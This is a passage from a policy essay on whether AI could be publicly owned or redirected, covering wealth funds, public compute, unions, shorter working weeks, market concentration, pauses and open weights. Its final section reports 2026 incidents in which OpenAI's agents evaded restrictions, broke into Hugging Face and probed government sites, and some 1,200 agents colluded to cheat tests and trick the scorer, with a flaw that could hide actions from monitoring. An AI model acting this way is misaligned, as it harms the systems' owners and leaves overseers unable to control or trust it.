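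Government shareholding also creates conflicts of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a referee with a stake in one of the teams is no longer neutral. Trump has said he considered a public stake in Nvidia, and he personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of its shares. Sanders's bill bars commissioners from owning shares in the companies and limits the president's power to dismiss commissioners. These provisions would help with personal corruption, but the government would still have an interest in the share price when it writes safety rules.

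Full nationalisation would give the public all the votes. If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, buying them outright at market prices would cost about $14 trillion, nearly half of what the US economy produces in a year. Most other governments couldn't buy the companies from their American shareholders even if they had the money. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund and cited Sanders's proposal, according to Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026). Malaysia hosts data centres but doesn't own the companies that run them, and so far it has bargained with them instead. Google, whose investment Anwar puts at $15 billion, agreed in return to train 1,000 young people and put about $146 million, roughly 1% of that investment, into water infrastructure.

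### Public computers and public models

A government can also leave the companies alone and build its own AI. It buys chips and lends them to researchers and public bodies, who then don't have to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Whoever runs the computing facility decides which projects can use it. This doesn't change the companies' own models, and the government still has to buy chips from the same few suppliers.

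California's plan for such a facility is called CalCompute. A September 2025 state law provided for a consortium to design it but made the consortium's work depend on a later appropriation. The design was due by 1 January 2027, so CalCompute is still better evidence of what legislators want than of what a public facility can do. New York has made more progress with Empire AI, a university consortium announced in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money, though that is only about 3% of what Google is reportedly investing in Malaysia.

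Switzerland has used public computers to build a public AI model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Its developers published the parameters, the code and a full account of the training data. They also made some choices that a company might not have made, drawing on more than a thousand languages and removing material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if it had been collected before the owner objected.

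A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the model's scale. Training takes about six computing operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Sanders's wealth fund bill counts a company as selling AI services only if its model took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶. Apertus falls below both. It shows that public institutions can build a capable model with different priorities, but not that they can keep up with the frontier.

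Apertus is also not quite what left-accelerationists mean by taking technology over. The Swiss team built a new model using Nvidia's chips and published research, much of it from private laboratories, rather than redirecting a company's model. This is a kind of repurposing, but only of hardware and knowledge, and OpenAI and its rivals lose nothing except perhaps some customers. A city that wanted to use Apertus in its schools and clinics would still need servers, staff and money to run it.

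### Letting users leave

Srnicek's proposals for open standards and data portability would cost governments much less. A company whose customers can leave has to treat them better, and a new public or cooperative service can attract people who would otherwise stay with the assistant they have.

The economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis thinks people will stay with their AI assistants for emotional reasons as well as to keep their history. In *Can we escape AI slavery?* (2026), he expects assistants to become so important to their users that switching would feel like a painful divorce. He wants governments to begin by requiring competing services to work together (interoperability), and to rethink property rights over data and computing infrastructure later.

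Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to data portability, which lets them obtain the personal data they have provided to a company and take it elsewhere. European regulators interpret this to include records of how someone used a service, but not the conclusions the company drew from them. A person could therefore probably take years of conversations to another AI assistant, but not the profile that made the old one convenient. The new assistant might be able to infer much the same profile from the conversations, so this limit may matter less for AI than it did for social media.

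Portability moves some power from companies to their customers, but it gives customers no power over the large cloud-computing companies, whose infrastructure, as Varoufakis points out, anyone building serious AI has to use. It also does little for people who never chose the system, such as a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm, because she can't switch to a different employer's system by exporting her data.

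### Bargaining over AI at work

For her, a union contract would be more useful. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, won one of the first major agreements on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Under the agreement, studios can't require writers to use AI, must tell them when material they are given is AI-generated, and can't treat AI as an author to reduce a writer's credit. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

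The contract changed how an industry uses AI without changing the models. It didn't settle whether companies may train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved its right to fight over that separately. Winning the contract depended on writers being able to stop production, and a call-centre worker whom a model could already replace has much less leverage.

Some socialists want workers to have authority over AI itself. In *AI Socialism*, Chapman (2026) proposes that a nurses' union help govern software that writes clinical notes, and that elected councils of technicians, content moderators and others see companies' budgets and safety reports. He would add seats for patients and tenants, since AI can harm people who don't work with it. Chapman says these are ideas for pilot projects and don't yet exist at scale. He also reports that the Democratic Socialists of America, the largest socialist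 organisation in the United States, condemns AI layoffs in its programme but hasn't settled how a socialist society would develop AI.

### Turning higher productivity into a shorter week

The shorter working week is the clearest test of whether workers gain from AI, because anyone can do the sum. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 20% and a firm keeps its total output the same. Work that took five days now takes

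5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 4.2 days.

That falls a little short of the full day off that the podcast host suggested to Srnicek. Working four days instead of five with the same output requires a 25% gain in hourly productivity, because 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. If weekly pay stays the same, hourly pay rises by the same percentage as productivity, and the firm's wage cost per unit of output doesn't change.

The price of AI is also part of the dispute, because the firm has to pay for it. If the AI costs 5% of the firm's original output, workers must produce 105% of the old total for the firm to be no worse off. With productivity 20% higher, this takes 5 × 1.05 ÷ 1.2, or nearly 4.4 days. An AI company that could charge much more would take most of the gain, leaving the employer and the workers to divide the rest. Although cheap open models don't give workers a vote, they would therefore help to shorten the week.

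The employer can use the same 20% gain in other ways. It can keep everyone at work for five days and sell more, or it can keep output constant and dismiss one worker in six, since five people can now do the work of six. The employer makes this choice unless somebody stops it, and a shorter week at full pay benefits it least.

So the people who set hours at each workplace must have the power to turn the gain into time off. A union can win shorter hours in a contract, but the United Auto Workers demanded a 32-hour week without loss of pay in 2023 and settled without it. Congress could require overtime pay after 32 hours, as Sanders proposed in a 2024 bill that didn't pass. Workers who owned their firm could vote for shorter hours, though they might prefer the money.

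Public ownership of AI companies would do little to shorten working hours. Sanders's fund could vote for shorter hours at OpenAI, but it would have no vote at an insurance company that used OpenAI's models to process claims, unless that company also did enough AI business for the tax to apply. His $1,000 payment is less than a typical full-time worker in the US earns in a week, while a worker who took all of a 20% productivity gain as time off would have about 40 more days off a year.

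The gains would also be uneven. Programmers might benefit quickly, while a care worker who has to sit with a patient through the night would benefit very little. A four-day week for everyone would therefore mean hiring more care workers and paying them out of gains made elsewhere, which requires government action as well as union bargaining.

### Morozov's objection to the neutral kit

All of these plans treat AI mostly as something to own, buy or use. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks the left has long made this mistake. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he writes that socialism treats technology as "a neutral kit to be dropped into better institutions". On this view, socialists will make good use of the same railways and language models that capitalists use badly.

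Morozov draws on a line of writers who rejected this view. The historian David Noble, for example, found that when factories could automate in more than one way, managers chose methods that moved knowledge from the workers to themselves, even when those methods were somewhat less efficient. A workers' government that took over such a factory would inherit machines designed to take knowledge away from its workers.

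Morozov thinks language models reflect similar choices. A company decided that the model should talk like a person, which encourages users to become attached to it. Its safety training reflects a view of what is polite or too risky to say. Even the habit of picturing AI as one large general-purpose model in a distant data centre comes from decisions about scale and ownership. This resembles Dean's claim that AI is capital, but Morozov doesn't conclude that people should stop AI. He believes technologies contain possibilities that capitalism has suppressed and others might recover, which is close to the manifesto's bet.

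He tests the idea on the economist Aaron Benanav's design for a socialist economy, one of the most detailed on paper. People would receive credits to spend on consumption, while firms would trade in separate points. Firms couldn't turn leftover points into personal income or keep them for future investment. Elected investment boards in each industry, with members representing workers, consumers, the wider public and technical experts, would decide which large projects to fund. The boards would judge projects by their benefits to the environment, the quality of work, free time and care, and would not require a financial return. A public database called the Data Matrix would show the boards the likely costs of each choice.

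Morozov mainly objects that boards can't judge AI by values that AI is already changing. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of daily life, and using them has already changed how the people who might now vote on it think about writing, teaching and friendship. He also imagines a board ordering AI to be fair, private and energy-efficient, and users still feeling that somebody had designed it without consulting them. He would prefer many experiments. For example, a city might run open models trained on its own documents, under rules set by residents, and artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages.

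Benanav replied in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that Morozov had forgotten scarcity. In Benanav's system, a school could try out existing AI tools using its ordinary budget. But an application built for the whole district, with new hardware and technical staff, might cost 20 to 30 million points. If the education sector had 100 million points to invest that year, funding the project would mean that other schools went without repairs or new buildings. Benanav would rather have an elected board make that choice in public than leave it to investors or lobbyists.

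He also denies that AI is unique in changing the people who use it. Having a child or moving to another country also changes what people value, but they still have to decide whether to do it. In his system, people would argue over actual projects and revise their priorities as they saw the results, without first agreeing on a list of values.

Benanav is plainly right about scarcity. A chip training a city's model can't train a hospital's at the same time, and Morozov's experiments would need a lot of chips. But Benanav's low opinion of AI is now harder to defend. A few months after he wrote that AI agents were often announced and never delivered, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He would prefer to spend the money on green energy, and he might be right, but he now needs a better argument than that AI doesn't work.

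Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, answered that he had never opposed collective control or said that boards would stifle innovation. His complaint was that values lose their meaning as they pass from a public debate to a board, then to a firm and finally to a user, which he saw as a form of alienation. He added that firms in Benanav's economy would still have to balance their budgets or face receivership, so they would pursue care and sustainability efficiently, as firms learned to do under capitalism. He also doubts that anyone would fight for a socialism of meetings when Silicon Valley offers them tools for making things today. In his view, people who build something of their own with an AI coding agent get a taste of freedom that no investment board provides.

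Morozov makes a good political point there, and it applies to Sanders's commission as much as to Benanav's boards. But he admits that he offers a "mood board" where Benanav wanted blueprints. He replies that scarcity is itself a product of history, but this doesn't increase the supply of chips. The two positions are also more compatible than either writer allows. Benanav leaves small experiments free of his boards, and Morozov wants institutions that support experiments "at scale, with real resources", which would need some way to allocate those resources. Neither explains how people would get from the present economy to the one he proposes.

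Morozov's argument gives left-accelerationists a reason to redesign AI as well as change who owns it. He has not shown that redesign is impossible, and Apertus is modest evidence that it can be done. The chatty interface is among the easier things to change, since a developer can put a different one on the same model in weeks. Behaviors that come from the training data or years of commercial testing are much harder to find, let alone remove.

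### Cybersyn and the Lucas plan

Morozov and Benanav also disagree about Stafford Beer, the British management consultant who designed Chile's Project Cybersyn. Benanav regards Beer's cybernetics as a theory of how a system keeps itself stable, which explains little about where new goals come from. Morozov replies that Beer wanted systems that could transform themselves. The short-lived project doesn't settle the disagreement, but it does show that a government could use machines built by others for its own purposes.

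When Salvador Allende's government brought in Beer in 1971, it had nationalised much of Chilean industry and was struggling to keep track of it. Beer's team connected factories to the capital by telex, which sent typed messages over wires. Factories reported figures on production, supplies and absences, and a mainframe program checked them for unusual changes so that officials could learn of a shortage before it stopped a production line. The team also worked on a simulator of the economy and built a prototype control room, with screens on the walls and seven chairs with buttons in their armrests.

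The telexes and the mainframe were ordinary commercial equipment, and Beer's methods had come from advising companies. In that sense the Chileans redirected capitalist technology, although they wrote new software for it. The telex network, the plainest part of the system, proved the most useful. When truck owners went on strike against the government in October 1972, officials used it to find out which roads were open and to send the remaining trucks where people needed them most. By May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised companies were taking part to some degree. The control room never came into regular use. General Augusto Pinochet's coup on 11 September 1973 overthrew the government and ended the project.

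Cybersyn was a state project that lost its state backing. The workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft parts, had skills and machines but never controlled the company. About half of its business was military. As the company cut jobs in the 1970s, union representatives from its factories asked their members what else they could make with the same equipment. In January 1976 they published a plan with around 150 products, including heat pumps, wind turbines, kidney machines, a hybrid car engine and a bus that could run on both roads and rails.

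These were serious proposals from people who knew how to build things, and the workers made prototypes of a few, including the road-rail vehicle. Management refused to negotiate over the plan because it regarded the choice of products as its own decision. The Labour government and the national union leaders gave the workers little effective help, and the company kept cutting jobs. In 1981 it dismissed Mike Cooley, an engineer and one of the plan's leading authors.

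Both attempts ended for political reasons, not because the machines were unsuitable. This gives left-accelerationists only limited support, because Cybersyn didn't run long enough to show whether it could plan an economy well, or whether workers would have had more say in it than the engineers and managers who designed its models. Nor did anyone find out how many of the Lucas products people would have bought.

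AI researchers may have more power than the Lucas engineers had, because few people can do their work and rival companies compete to hire them. Protests from OpenAI's staff made Brockman drop a $25 million political donation. If a few hundred researchers at one laboratory wrote their own plan for its models and threatened to leave, management would have to read it. But many of them own shares in their employer, so a plan that gave up profit would cost them a lot of their own money, which wasn't true for the Lucas engineers.

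### Which parts of an AI system could change direction

Chips are technically the easiest part to redirect because they can run many kinds of software. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus, for example, also runs weather forecasts. A government that took over a data centre could give its machines different work the next day. Keeping the machines up to date would be harder, because chips become obsolete within a few years and the replacements come from a handful of companies, mostly in other countries. A facility such as CalCompute would show that public control of chips works if it were still replacing its hardware on schedule two or three generations later, under governments of different parties.

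Developers can build applications by adapting an open model to a school's curriculum or a hospital's forms at a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. The difficulty is in how workplaces use them. If software saves a nurse an hour a day, her employer can let her spend that time with her current patients or assign her more. To find out which happens, researchers could compare hours, staffing and pay after a year or two at hospitals that use the same software under different union contracts. If the contracts made no difference, bargaining over deployment would be much weaker than Srnicek hopes.

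A trained model is easy to copy, but only some of its behaviour is easy to change. A new owner with the parameters could train it further to give different answers, speak another language or refuse different requests. The model would still have whatever the first developer put into the original training, including faults that nobody had noticed. Sanders's fund would hold only shares in the company that has the parameters, not the parameters themselves. A direct test would be to give the same model to a public team and a company's own team, then have teachers or patients judge the results without knowing which team produced them. If the public team had to start from scratch to satisfy them, Morozov would be largely right about models.

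The aims of training are the hardest part to redirect. These include what developers reward a model for and which abilities they fund next. They depend on thousands of decisions by researchers and managers, most of whom expect the company to sell the result, so replacing half the board wouldn't change those aims quickly. Developers also can't yet make a model adopt exactly the aims they choose, as OpenAI found out in July, and a public owner would face the same problem.

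Left-accelerationists would have good evidence for their claim if a company with public directors gave up a profitable product, such as AI companions that keep people talking, moved its best researchers to something people needed more but couldn't pay for, and kept doing so when its rivals pulled ahead. No frontier AI company has been under public ownership, so none has shown this. Intel isn't evidence either, because the government took shares there without asking for a say in what the company makes.

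## Whether slowing AI weakens or protects the largest firms

Even without nationalization, a pause or strict rules could change which AI companies lead. Both left-wing and right-wing accelerationists have reasons to think restraint would protect the current leaders, while many supporters of restraint think rapid development protects them. The question is hard to settle partly because the largest companies are in different businesses. A rule that delayed OpenAI's next model might do little harm to Amazon, which rents out the computers that models run on.

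### Srnicek's four layers

Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires* (2026) divides the AI industry into four layers. According to *AI interregnum*, Čerkez's (2026) review of the book, the bottom layer is hardware, mainly chips. The next is infrastructure, meaning data centres and the cloud services that rent them out, followed by the models and then the applications people use. Some of the book's market figures are already out of date.

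The book puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processing units, the chips most AI runs on, at up to 92%. The nearest figure for 2026 is based on research papers rather than market share: Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of the AI chips that researchers name in published work. Nvidia's share of all AI computing power must be lower, because Google designs its own chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Who owns the world's compute?* that Google holds about 25% of the computing power sold since 2022 and that its own chips provide three-quarters of this, or nearly a fifth of the total.

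In infrastructure, the book put the combined cloud market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at around 64%. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives them 26%, 19% and 16% for the third quarter of 2026, or 61% together. The model layer is more competitive. In Epoch AI's May table of overall capability, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152. The application layer is the most crowded, but a big company can still do very well there. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users.

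Srnicek uses this analysis to dispute the claim that nobody needs to worry about Big Tech because each new technology ruins the companies that dominated the last one. He told The Blockchain Socialist that this was "plain wrong" about AI, which needs the data, computing power and money that the big companies already have. Many people expected chatbots to destroy Google's search business, but Google put AI into its search engine and became a leading AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are new and powerful, but according to Epoch AI they depend almost entirely on the largest cloud and internet companies for computing power. The big companies can also get what they want from a start-up by hiring away its staff instead of buying it. Srnicek calls this "control without ownership", and Čerkez notes that it avoids the scrutiny a merger would bring.

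The recent figures only partly support Srnicek. The three cloud companies had 63% of the market a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), so their share has fallen slightly. SpaceX, which bought xAI, and Anthropic have entered the top ten with 3% and 2%. But the market grew by 55% over the year, so the big three's combined quarterly revenue rose from roughly $67 billion to $102 billion. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told TelecomTV that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation (*AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). Ownership of AI chips, however, became more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

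### How speed helps the largest companies

All this happened while no law required anyone to slow down, which is the best evidence that speed favours the big companies. The main reason is cost. Google spent about $200 million on its first Gemini model in 2023, and Srnicek says training costs have since been rising by orders of magnitude. The industry's investment in equipment and buildings is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If each generation of models costs several times more than the last, fewer companies can pay for the next one, and the rest have to ask a richer company for the money.

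The leading companies may also start to gain from using their own models to do research. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model on its research, and according to the same essay, this will matter much more within a few years. That would widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if the difference in their computing power stayed the same. The limits Amodei wants on using AI to build better AI would then fall mostly on the companies with the largest advantage.

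Public institutions also need time. California allowed about fifteen months just to design CalCompute, nearly four times as long as the leading companies' lead over open models, which Epoch measured at four months. The industry would change before public planners finished designing a computing facility for it. A pause would give them time but not money or staff, and a legislature that had refused to pay for CalCompute before a pause could refuse during one.

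### How restraint could help them

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that AI regulation would follow the pattern of Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it harmful, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling it illegally. He regards people who fear AI as the Baptists, and company heads who ask for rules as the bootleggers, since the rules could keep out competitors. Srnicek made no such claim in the podcast interview. The left-wing argument, that a halt gives companies time to secure their property if it leaves that property alone, is an inference from the older texts.

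Rules can favour big companies by imposing fixed costs. Suppose audits and paperwork cost every AI developer $5 million a year. That would be 25% of revenue for a company that earned $20 million, but only 0.05% for one that earned $10 billion. The small company might give up or sell itself to the large one.

This objection is serious for rules that apply to everyone, but weak for rules that apply to frontier models. The same $5 million would add only 2.5% to the $200 million cost of the first Gemini, so anyone who could afford to train such a model could probably afford the audit. Legislators can also exempt small developers. By Epoch's estimates, for example, the leading Chinese open models of 2025 took 4 or 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a twentieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

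Preventing companies from shaping the rules is harder. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) warns that the system proposed in *Pacing the Frontier* could make the frontier companies "indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules". Regulators need technical knowledge that mostly exists inside the companies, and a company has an interest in proposing a test that its own model already passes. Under the White House accord, the six signatories were meeting to set standards within weeks of the article. But this is a reason to have public evaluators with their own staff and computers rather than to abandon regulation, because without rules the companies would have even more control over the standards.

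A data-centre moratorium could protect incumbents in a cruder way, much as a ban on new housing lets landlords raise the rent. If Congress banned new data centres, anyone who needed more computing power would have to rent it from existing owners, and five companies own most of it. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably pay more, and a university or a start-up might get nothing. But the owners would lose their planned growth, and Nvidia would lose sales. A moratorium that capped rental prices or reserved some capacity for public use would benefit the owners much less.

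These companies already want different things from the government. A review of *Silicon Empires* in Public Seminar explains that Nvidia favours open trade because it wants to sell chips everywhere, while companies such as OpenAI want to restrict foreign access to them. They would probably also disagree about a pause. A year without new frontier models would hurt OpenAI more than it would hurt a cloud company that could keep renting out its machines to run existing models.

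### What a six-month halt would do to the leaders

The effect on the model companies depends largely on whom a pause binds. An illustration with round numbers makes this easier to see. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Suppose that both groups normally make one month's progress each month, and that a government stops only the leaders for six months. If the followers keep going at a fraction *r* of their usual speed, the leaders finish the halt ahead by

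4 − 6*r* months.

At full speed (*r* = 1), the followers end up two months ahead. At half speed, they are still one month behind. They catch up exactly at two-thirds of their usual speed.

Suppose the government limits everyone's computing power, and this halves everyone's rate of progress. After six months, the leaders and the followers have each made as much progress as they used to make in three, so the leaders are as far ahead in ability as before. But at the new speed, the followers would need eight months to cover the distance that used to take them four. People who want to weaken OpenAI and people who want to protect it could therefore both call their proposals a pause.

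*r* is hard to estimate because followers partly depend on the leaders. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a developer with a tenth of the computing power has three ways to keep up. It can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on text that the leaders' models produce, which is loosely called distillation. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect poorer developers to be better at invention, and most of the big ideas have come from companies with a lot of computing power. Copying works but takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 about seven months after its release. Distillation probably lets a follower use several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

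Other evidence is mixed. Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, doubts in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Chinese companies rely on the strongest American models as much as people think. If followers could skip much of the experimenting, they would probably spend a larger share of their computing power on final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) does not.

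Even a pure imitator would gain from a halt at first, because the leaders' latest models would already be on sale. An imitator that needed four months to copy a model would match the leaders' last release after four months and then have nothing left to copy. It could not overtake the leaders, as an independent developer could. The leaders could also stop imitators from catching up by keeping their best models private, which the essay mentions as a possibility.

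The calculation also leaves out what the leading firms would do during the halt. Most of the computing power that AI developers use for research goes to experiments, not to the final training runs that a pause would stop. If the law allowed small experiments, OpenAI could keep its research lead even while its lead in the rankings temporarily disappeared. It could spend six months improving its methods and collecting chips, then release a much better model soon after the halt.

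The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill starts at 10²⁵ training operations, so it would mostly restrict the leading companies. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, a strong open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An American developer working at that scale could use about 1.7 times as much computing power before the pause applied. Epoch's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, well above the limit. But most of the companies behind the leaders in Epoch's data are Chinese, and an American law would not bind them. A pause designed this way might weaken OpenAI without giving much help to a public laboratory or a new American company.

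The size of the gap is disputed. Epoch AI estimated it at three months in October 2025 and four months in May, which suggests a slight widening. *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch's findings, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. But SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, finds that open models catch up twice as fast with each generation. These findings can both be true, because SemiAnalysis measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of a new kind, and by then the leaders have released better ones.

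### Why left and right both like open weights

Open-weight models are one of the few subjects on which left-accelerationists and right-wing accelerationists want roughly the same thing. In July 2026 a group of technology companies defended these models in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared the letter in his first post on X to argue against a possible ban. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, also reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from limiting open models on safety grounds.

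According to the letter, open models let a hospital or a small business use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task or depending on one supplier. They also create competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers. The letter concedes that a company can't take back a model once it has released the weights. But it argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", to fund computing power and datasets for start-ups and researchers, and to leave distillation mostly alone.

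Andreessen's firm signed it, and the argument suits him because it favors limiting the power of large companies through competition, without government interference. More surprisingly, Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed too, though Anthropic did not. Most of these companies could profit from open models. A hospital that downloads a free model still needs chips from Nvidia or a server from Amazon to run it. If models became cheap and interchangeable, more of the profit would probably go to chip and cloud companies, which face less competition. Open weights are therefore much better at limiting the power of model companies than that of cloud companies.

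Srnicek wants open models for a different purpose: to fill the shared repository, so that countries would not have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Governments would jointly contribute to the repository, which would also include software used with the models, such as the agent program OpenClaw. He and the letter's signatories could agree on public funding for datasets and testing tools, but they would disagree about regulation, since Srnicek wants strict rules for the most dangerous open models.

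His plan also depends on somebody continuing to release good models. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", but in 2026 Meta released its new flagship model without the weights. Alibaba, whose open models had been among the most popular, began keeping its best ones closed. Srnicek suspects that training has become too expensive for companies to give the results away, and expects the gap between open and closed models to widen. A common collection that relies on models released by companies could go out of date quickly, so governments would have to pay for at least some of the models, as Switzerland did with Apertus.

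Truthout makes the broader complaint that the open-weights letter and *Pacing the Frontier* both leave ownership unchanged. Open weights distribute a company's product more widely, and pacing puts the most advanced systems under special management, but neither gives workers or the public any more ownership than before. Truthout also points out that most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers do not publish the complete training code or enough information about the data. Someone who downloads one can run and change it without knowing how the company made it or treated the people who labelled the data.

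This is accurate about both letters, and left-accelerationists should take it seriously, since a public that only has access to a model still can't decide what its developer builds next. But access is useful even without ownership, because a city that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the company raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Truthout accepts that open weights may give researchers in poorer countries some real independence. Pacing also would not have to leave the companies in charge. A government could let a company train a frontier model only if it gave the public a seat on its board or gave universities some computing power. The employees' letter neither asks for such conditions nor rules them out.

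### What local disputes over data centres have achieved

Srnicek believes that local protests win concessions but don't stop data centres, because companies build elsewhere. Known cases include a concession, a withdrawn proposal and a search for another site. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large planned data centre that would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that needs little water but more electricity. In September Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis just before the council was due to vote. In October Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another nearby.

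Companies have also made concessions that apply everywhere. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and to stop asking local governments for property tax cuts. These are two of the conditions Srnicek said towns should demand. The promise is voluntary, but it supports his view that widespread protest gives bargaining power even to towns that have not protested.

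A few prominent disputes can't show how common each outcome is. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion in American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Protests do stop some projects, then, but these sums are small beside the industry's annual spending. The count doesn't show how often companies later built a blocked data centre in another county, which matters most for Srnicek's argument.

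Local opposition may also favour the biggest companies. Microsoft can lose a site, pay for a new power line and carry on with dozens of other projects. A small cloud company that has borrowed money for a single data centre might not survive a year's delay. If every town demanded the same expensive conditions, residents would be better off, but the industry might become more concentrated. A town could partly avoid this effect by basing its charges on the size of the project.

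### What evidence would settle the argument

The effect of a pause on competition would be best judged about a year after it ended. During the pause, followers would almost certainly seem to catch up because the leaders would not be releasing anything. If the leaders regained their lead within a few months of resuming, the pause would have made little difference to competition. If several new developers were still close behind them after a year, Andreessen's warning about protected incumbents would look wrong, at least for a pause of that design.

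To measure the effect of audits and licences, researchers could count the new companies that train models above the legal threshold each year, before and after a law takes effect, and ask companies below the threshold why they stay there. A drop in new entrants would support the accelerationists only if it was larger than in countries without the law, since rising costs would keep some companies out anyway. The effect of a data-centre moratorium would show up sooner, in the price of renting chips. A sharp rise in chip rental prices and in cloud companies' profits would mean that the moratorium was enriching the owners of existing data centres.

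The opposite claim, that speed concentrates power, can already be tested. If it is right, the five largest owners' share of AI computing power should keep rising from 71%, and the gap between open and closed models should keep growing, as long as nobody is forced to slow down. If SemiAnalysis's trend continues and newer cloud companies keep taking customers from Amazon, pause advocates will need to rely on their other arguments.

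What governments do during a pause also matters to the left. If a state used the time to hire researchers, buy chips and train a model that schools and hospitals chose to use, the companies' hold on AI would weaken even if OpenAI kept its lead.

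## Whether the dangers of advanced AI change the argument

A plan to take over a technology assumes that the new owner can direct it, as a city that buys a bus company can change the routes. A government that took over an AI company would receive models that sometimes act outside the limits their developers set, and the change of ownership would not itself change the models. If nobody can reliably control the most capable systems, left-accelerationists have to decide whether to take them over anyway, stop them first, or do both.

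### The 2026 incidents and the pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to cut them off from the internet, and it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around its restrictions and broke into parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages to help each other cheat on the tests, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer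 worked so that they could trick it. This wouldn't have helped them cheat, because the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their AI hacked into other companies' systems, though NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the incidents outside OpenAI as less severe.

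OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. It stopped again in September. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, it announced the second halt hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger, a research model that had gained limited internet access that month. The halt lasted 11 days. Anthropic then announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard's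 *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

Amodei had dismissed the 2023 pause because he saw no good use for the time, but OpenAI found one when it paused training in September. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which it fixed before resuming on 1 October. Even a short halt can therefore allow time for some safety work. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations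 had not verified this by late October.

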